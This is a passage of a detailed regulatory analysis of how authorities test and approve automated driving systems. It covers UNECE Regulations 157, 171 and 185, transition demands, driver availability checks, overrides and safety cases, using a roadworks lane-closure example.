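The Commission's scientific service has published voluntary guidance on these rules, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025). According to its section on testing, the manufacturer carries out most of the tests. The authority agrees on the test parameters, checks the evidence and chooses which tests to conduct or witness. It must conduct some physical tests but decides how many. The guidance doesn't discuss takeovers by a safety driver.

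Under this division of work, most takeovers will probably happen with no official present. A manufacturer that voids a run after an awkward takeover may be acting in good faith, but the authority can't judge that from the successful tests alone. The authority should ask for a list of every run, including void and inconclusive ones, with the reason for each decision. It could then witness tests of the situations in which drivers intervened most often.

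According to Ciuffo and colleagues, the manufacturer needs evidence that the vehicle obeys the traffic rules in every EU country included in its ODD, but the approval authority does not have to test in each one. If a shuttle misreads a lane-closure sign in Belgium and its safety driver takes over, a Spanish authority may learn of the takeover only from the manufacturer's records.

The Commission's model test report has entries for each test's objective, conditions, measurements, acceptance criteria and results, plus a comparison with the manufacturer's documents. It has no separate entry for interventions, but the assessor can record them under the results, and should do so even when the final result is a pass.

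### Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation

According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum in March that drafts of the new UN rules for automated driving depended more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case, and monitoring and reporting in use than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". UN News reported that the safety management system must be audited and cover the whole life of the automated driving system.

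A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or another designated assessor then reviews the case. The draft global regulation doesn't set a single performance threshold, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by Sidley, another law firm.

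*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) discusses a safety target that the EU rules give as an example: one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence through driving alone would take about 30 million hours, even if nobody died. No authority can run a test that long before approval, so it has to rely on other evidence about how the manufacturer designed and checked the system.

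In a safety case, a takeover is evidence for or against a particular claim. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will either leave a closed lane safely or stop before the cones, and supports this with 200 track runs, several months of road driving and many simulations. If the safety driver then brakes at roadworks because the car has done neither, the manufacturer must explain why. It might find a fault and correct it, narrow the claim to roadworks with advance warning signs, or show that the car still had time to stop. An assessor should accept the last explanation only if evidence from that run or similar ones supports it.

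This approach stops manufacturers from dismissing a takeover just because it happened outside the official tests, but a persuasive explanation can make a real failure look like an exception. Under fixed tests, a car that hits the target fails, whatever the manufacturer's explanation. Authorities would do well to keep some fixed tests for situations such as a blocked lane, and to ask manufacturers to state in advance which takeovers would count against which claims.

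UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers "confirmatory testing" as part of the compliance assessment. The published summaries of the new regulations and guidance don't mention how to score a safety driver's intervention or who should sit at the controls. A manufacturer preparing for approval should check the full texts for both and raise any gap with the authority. It should also discard early drafts, because UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) lists late changes to the fallback requirements and data recording specifications.

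The two sets of rules have different legal effects. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that 12 parties, including China, the EU and the United States, voted to establish the global technical regulation, now No. 26, on 24 June 2026, and three abstained. It doesn't bind anyone until a country or the EU adopts it through its own rules. According to the United Nations notice, Regulation 185, the type-approval version, can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

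Experts sent the guidance to the forum's November 2026 session for consideration, and it may be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Authorities could therefore receive their first applications about two months before they have agreed guidance on assessing them. GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, so a rule on takeovers could be added if authorities start to disagree.

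### China and the United States

China has separate national standards for testing automated driving on tracks, GB/T 41798, and on roads, GB/T 44719. It is also preparing a regulation based on the draft global rules. In January 2026, China's representative told UNECE's expert group that the national version would contain additional and more detailed provisions. China may treat a run that a European authority would repeat differently, so before testing there, a manufacturer should ask the test organisation how it counts interventions, how many successful runs it needs and how it treats vehicles that can't change lanes.

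The United States uses self-certification and, according to Inside Global Tech, has no federal safety rule in force for automated driving systems. A car can go on sale without a federal official watching it leave a closed lane, merge in heavy traffic or stop for cones. The existing safety standards don't fill that gap. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project on how 81 of them apply to unconventional vehicles, including those with automated driving systems.

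The US vote for the global regulation doesn't change this by itself. According to a Federal Register notice, each country that has signed the underlying agreement must start its own process to adopt some or all of the text. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and GlobalAutoRegs lists 31 July 2027 as the closing date for comments.

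## Approving systems that rely on the driver to take over

An approved Level 3 car may hand the driving back to its user, so the takeover is part of the product. The approval authority has to check that the car requests a takeover early enough, detects whether the user is able to respond, and stops safely if the user doesn't.

Regulation 157 sets fixed times for several of these steps. The figures below are from the March 2023 text, and GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the four later supplements list no changes to them.

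### The transition demand and the ten-second wait

Suppose that a Level 3 car is travelling at 80 km/h and its map data show that roadworks close its lane. The car can't make regular lane changes, so it issues a transition demand 300 metres before the cones. If the driver does nothing, UNECE's rules allow the following sequence:

| Time after the demand | What the car does | Distance to the cones |
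|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, and stops any film or game on its built-in display | 300 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, with a vibration or a jolt of the brakes | 211 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Switches on the hazard lights and starts a minimal risk manoeuvre | 78 m |
| About 15.6 s | Comes to a stop, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 16 m |

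The system keeps driving during the first ten seconds. It is allowed to slow down, but generally not to stop the car unless the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the road.

The car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, and UNECE sets no maximum. A manufacturer may give the driver more time if the car can still stop before an event known in advance. Ordinary drivers in simulators took over in 2.72 seconds on average, so ten seconds should be enough for most people, though not for somebody who has fallen asleep.

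After a severe failure, the system may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. UNECE's examples of severe vehicle failures are a loss of power, a brake failure and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The manufacturer has to declare which failures will trigger the manoeuvre immediately. A lesser fault that stops the system from meeting the regulation, such as one failed sensor, triggers an immediate transition demand, and the driver still gets the ten seconds to take over.

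During the manoeuvre, the system should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It may brake harder only to give a brief jolt that alerts the driver, or after a severe failure. The manoeuvre ends only when the driver takes over or the car has stopped. The system then switches itself off, and the driver can't use it again until the car is restarted. The hazard lights stay on, and the car won't move off without the driver's input.

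The authority must check the takeover demand, its escalation and the manoeuvre for both planned and unplanned events. Testers may trigger these events by simulating faults or taking the car to the edge of its ODD. They must simulate a fault in at least one component, but UNECE tells them not to test several component failures at once. The approval test therefore doesn't show how the car would respond if, for example, a sensor and a brake controller failed together.

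### Why faster systems must be able to change lanes

A system limited to 60 km/h may stop in its own lane. A system that operates above that speed must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The likely reason is that drivers coming up behind a stopped car need much more distance to stop at higher speeds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 45 metres to stop from 60 km/h, but 147 metres from 130 km/h. On a fast road, the hard shoulder is therefore usually a much safer place to stop than a traffic lane.

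UNECE requires the car to choose the stopping place with the lowest achievable risk, which may be the hard shoulder, an emergency bay, the slowest lane or its own lane. Even if the car can change lanes, it may do so only if that reduces the risk in the circumstances.

The system must also normally wait three seconds after the manoeuvre starts before changing lanes. In the example above, the car would by then be only 30 metres from the cones, too close to move gently onto the shoulder. The system may change lanes sooner if it would otherwise miss the stopping place, or if the lane change is no more critical than a regular one. A manufacturer that doesn't want to depend on these exceptions should make the car issue the demand earlier.

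### A closure known in advance and one found late

Although Regulation 157 lists roadworks among unplanned events, a closure that appears in the car's map data well before the car arrives seems to be a planned event, like a motorway exit. The car must then issue the demand early enough to stop before the cones even if the driver never responds. With a ten-second wait and braking at 4 m/s², the minimum distance is:

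d = 10*v* + *v*²/8

At 80 km/h this is 284 metres, so a demand at 300 metres is only just early enough.

If workers put the cones out an hour ago and the map doesn't show them, the car must detect them with its own sensors and immediately demand that the driver take over. UNECE sets a minimum forward detection range for each maximum speed that a manufacturer declares, and the table is based on a system travelling at its maximum speed with only that range.

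| Speed | Latest demand for a known closure | Minimum detection range | Time to the cones from that range | Distance needed to stop at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 201 m | 46 m | 2.8 s | 28 m |
| 80 km/h | 284 m | 60 m | 2.7 s | 49 m |
| 100 km/h | 374 m | 90 m | 3.2 s | 77 m |
| 130 km/h | 524 m | 150 m | 4.2 s | 130 m |

When the car detects the closure this late, it can't wait ten seconds for the driver to take over, so the system has to brake by itself. At 80 km/h it has about half a second to start braking. On a slippery road, where it can't brake at 5 m/s², it must drive more slowly so that it can stop within the distance it can see.

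A car that can't change lanes at all is limited to 60 km/h and would stop behind the cones. The 80 km/h car can change lanes only as part of a minimal risk manoeuvre, so it would probably stop there too. The driver would then have to pull out from a standstill.

A takeover during this braking could make things worse. During a transition demand, the system can switch off when an attentive driver takes hold of the wheel. If the 80 km/h car detects the cones at 60 metres and the driver grabs the wheel two seconds later, the car is still travelling at about 53 km/h, with 21 metres left. If the system released the brakes then, the driver would have about 1.5 seconds before reaching the cones.

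UNECE limits this danger by requiring the car's separate emergency braking system to stay on when the lane keeping system switches off. It also allows the lane keeping system to delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until a collision is no longer imminent. This delay is optional, so an assessor should ask what the manufacturer has chosen and test it with a soft target.

The car is therefore always meant to back up the driver's response. It stops if the driver ignores the demand to take over, and it brakes without waiting if there is too little time. Both protections depend on the car detecting the cones. If it doesn't, it will neither brake nor issue a demand, and the driver may be watching a film and not notice them either. UNECE says that a single perception error "should not" create a hazard, and the manufacturer must show how its design prevents this. The track tests with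 a blocked lane check part of that claim.

### How the car checks that the driver is available

Because the driver of a Level 3 system may look away from the road, UNECE requires the system to check that the driver is in the seat, has the seat belt fastened, and is available to respond.

Under the first two checks, the car must issue a transition demand if the driver is out of the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt.

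To treat the driver as available, the system must have detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds. Examples are blinking, a deliberate head or body movement, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. If it has detected fewer than two, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the driver still doesn't respond, it must issue a transition demand (a request to take over) within 15 seconds.

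A driver who falls asleep just after last showing signs of availability could therefore sleep for 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the demand to take over, and another 10 before the car starts its minimal risk manoeuvre. At 80 km/h, the car covers about 1.2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. This delay is acceptable only because the system is doing all the driving, and it would be very dangerous in a car that relied on the driver to notice hazards.

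The manufacturer must provide evidence to justify the signs it uses to judge whether a driver is available, and the authority must verify the system's checks on the driver during the tests. Testers can easily leave a seat belt unfastened to see whether the system detects it. A driver who is awake and blinking but too absorbed in a game to respond quickly is harder to test for, because that driver may well meet the criteria for availability.

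### What happens when the driver uses the controls

A driver can take over at any time, without waiting for a demand. The effect depends on which control the driver uses and whether they are holding the steering wheel.

| Control | Effect on the system | Check in the approval tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | Overrides the steering if the input is strong and long enough; switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel | The driver steers while holding the wheel |
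| Brake | Overrides the speed control if the driver brakes harder than the system; switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel | The driver brakes harder than the system, and also brakes while holding the wheel |
| Accelerator | May override the speed control within the system's limits; switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel | The driver speeds up within those limits, and also accelerates while holding the wheel |
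| Off switch | Switches the system off if the driver is in control of the steering | Testers check the protection against accidental use |

If a driver brakes with both hands off the wheel, the car slows but the system keeps steering. If the driver presses either pedal beyond a threshold meant to exclude accidental inputs, the car must also issue a transition demand. Pressing the brake firmly therefore starts the ten-second wait, even if the driver only wanted more space behind a lorry.

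UNECE does not specify a force for the steering threshold. The manufacturer chooses the force and duration and must justify them to the technical service. The threshold must depend partly on whether the driver is attentive. The system treats a driver as attentive if it can confirm that they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or keeping their head turned mainly towards the driving task. Presumably the aim is for the system to let a driver who is watching the road take over with a light movement, but ignore a similar nudge from someone reaching for a bag.

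Attentiveness is a stricter condition than availability. A driver watching a film on the car's display may be available but isn't attentive, so they can't end a transition demand just by resting a hand on the wheel.

The system may reduce or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input would create an imminent risk of collision. At the cones, a startled driver might swerve left into the path of an overtaking car, and the system could prevent a serious crash by resisting the movement. But if the system wrongly detected a vehicle in an empty left lane, it might resist a swerve the driver needed to make. The manufacturer may also have the system handle overrides differently after a severe failure, but it must declare this strategy and the technical service must assess it.

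UNECE's checklist covers overrides by wheel, brake and accelerator, but it doesn't specifically list a test run in which the system suppresses the driver's input. An authority can add one by having the driver steer towards a soft target in the next lane, then make the same movement with the lane empty, to check that the car resists the steering only when the target is there.

Approved cars must record each transition demand, takeover and suppressed input, which can help investigators after a crash. But the cars only have to record times to the second, so investigators may be able to tell that the driver took over after the demand without knowing whether the response took 1.2 seconds or 1.8.

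These checks test the car and do not measure how quickly ordinary customers respond. UNECE mentions testing with "real end users" as one way to validate the design, but the manufacturer may use other methods. An authority should ask for results from such users, because an engineer who expects a demand to take over will probably respond faster than a customer watching a film.

### Regulation 171: noticing the failure without a demand

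The driver remains responsible for Level 2 assistance systems covered by Regulation 171 (UNECE, 2024). So if the car is approaching traffic cones and isn't changing lanes, the driver must notice, even if the car gives no warning.

*Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024) sets out the European Transport Safety Council's objections to letting these systems do more of the driving. In one example, which is close to the roadworks case, a system doesn't detect an obstacle in its lane. Regulation 157 requires the systems it covers to stop for a blocked lane, but an assistance system doesn't have to handle every situation in its ODD because the driver is supposed to step in.

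According to Mütze, the regulation's monitoring rules allow up to five seconds of distraction, 2.5 times what is considered safe. At 80 km/h, a driver who looks away for five seconds, starting 200 metres from the cones, looks back with 89 metres left. With a 1.5-second response and firm braking, the car needs 69 metres to stop. That leaves the driver less than a second to realise that the car isn't going to move over.

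The dispute in 2024 was about adding hands-off driving, in which the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road, and system-initiated manoeuvres, such as a lane change that the car makes without the driver's request or confirmation. The council wanted regulators to prohibit both at Level 2 until scientists agreed that they were safe. It did not object to short emergency manoeuvres, such as steering to a safe stop when a driver has become unresponsive.

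Mütze argues that drivers come to rely on assistance too much. One study cited in the article found that people with experience of such systems were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with the system on as when driving manually. IIHS has warned that drivers who trust a system too much may see a hazard developing and still not intervene, because they expect the car to handle it. In a fatal crash at Mountain View, California, in 2018, Tesla's Autopilot steered a car into the area between a motorway and an exit. Investigators found that the driver had not responded, probably because they were distracted by a game on a mobile phone.

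Mütze also considers it unfair to hold drivers responsible for manoeuvres they didn't choose, when nobody has trained them to supervise a machine. For motorways, the article's alternative is a Level 3 system, which takes over the responsibility as well as the driving.

There are reasonable arguments for approving systems that rely on the driver. UNECE presents driver assistance as a way to support drivers and improve road safety, and a driver who keeps watching can correct the system's mistakes. Mütze mentions a study that found no dangerous overtrust among users of Tesla's Autopilot, possibly because the system failed often enough to keep them alert. In BMW's test on Phoenix highways, hands-free drivers responded within 1.5 seconds when the car began to drift, though a missed lane change is harder to notice. Mütze calls the new monitoring rules "two steps forward". Level 3 can't replace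 driver assistance everywhere, because Regulation 157 covers only roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions.

This evidence does not establish whether the additions are safe. The crash reports show that overreliance can kill, but they do not show how the overall risk compares with that of manual driving. The study of Autopilot users is a problem for the system's defenders because it implies that drivers will pay less attention as the system improves.

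For a missed lane change, system-initiated manoeuvres are probably a greater problem than hands-off driving, which may add the time needed to reach for the wheel. A driver who has to order each lane change has a reason to look ahead and decide when to move. If the car has changed lanes by itself at the last 20 lane closures, the driver will naturally wait for it to do so again, and may lose several seconds before realising that it won't.

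By September 2024, the EU had granted exemptions that let Ford and BMW sell hands-off assistance. According to EUR-Lex, the UN vehicle forum could adopt changes to Regulation 171 at its session of 4 to 7 March 2025. Approvals under Regulation 171 may therefore refer to different versions of the rules, so comparing two cars requires checking which version applies to each.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), which took effect in June, added driver control assistance to the EU's list of requirements for whole-vehicle approval. Manufacturers may include these systems when they seek approval for cars built in unlimited numbers, but they don't have to. The Commission says it made the change to keep up with technical and regulatory developments. The change makes approval easier to obtain but doesn't address the council's objections.

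### Regulation 185 and the fallback user

The pending Regulation 185 also provides for a fallback user but handles timing differently. Sidley noted that the draft of the parallel global regulation set no numerical thresholds. It therefore had no equivalent of the four-second and ten-second limits, and a manufacturer would have to decide how long its users need to take over and justify that time in its safety case.

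The industry associations OICA and CLEPA support this flexibility. According to UNECE, they said at the June 2026 vote that a safety case based on established standards would ensure a high level of safety while leaving room for innovation. A fixed ten seconds is easier to test, but it can be too short for some designs and longer than necessary for others.

Under the new rules, the handover is a "deactivation procedure". Before the user takes control, the system must confirm that the user is "suitably engaged". The criteria include touching the steering wheel and, in the wording UNECE published in May 2026, looking at the area relevant to the driving task. If the system can't continue or hand over control, it falls back to a "mitigated risk condition", a safer state such as a stop.

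Some countries already want clearer rules. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council asked for a series of changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Several would bring the text closer to Regulation 157:

| Issue | Regulation 157 | Change requested for Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| The user is slow to respond | Stronger warning within 4 s | Stronger warnings if the user isn't re-engaging as expected |
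| The user never responds | Minimal risk manoeuvre after at least 10 s | Fallback to a mitigated risk condition once the available time has run out |
| There is too little time for a handover | The system must be able to stop before a blocked lane | Fallback to a mitigated risk condition, with no attempt at a handover |
| The user is watching a film on the car's display | The display switches off when the demand starts | The same, at the start of the deactivation procedure |

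These requests suggest that five experienced participants found the handover rules too vague to rely on. According to one request, the text doesn't clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. Without a definite start, an assessor can't measure how long the user had to respond. The requests don't prove that the adopted text would let a car drive into the cones after an unanswered demand. Sidley quotes a general requirement in the draft global text that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

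The group also asks for a gradual handover, in which the system would reduce its control as the user takes over and could take full control back if the car was no longer under safe control. That would help a driver who grabs the wheel while the car is braking for the cones. The group also wants to require drivers to be in a position to operate the controls, instead of requiring them to touch the steering wheel, and to accept a gaze that moves between several relevant areas. A driver checking the left mirror before pulling out would then still count as engaged.

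None of these changes is in force. The working group planned its next session for December 2026 in The Hague, and a separate workshop on applying the rules began in October.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 if it already has approval under the new regulation. If regulators adopt both texts as proposed, a manufacturer could seek approval under the new regulation and avoid the fixed ten-second wait. The authority reviewing that application should ask why the manufacturer's chosen time is at least as safe.

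Regulators also still have to work out how much of the driving the driver takes over. Under Regulation 157, the car must not switch automatically to another function that keeps steering or controlling its speed, although it may reduce its steering support gradually. For the new rules, GlobalAutoRegs lists transitions from automated driving to driver assistance as a topic for further work. If a car made such a switch just before the roadworks, the driver might take the wheel believing the car would still change lanes by itself.
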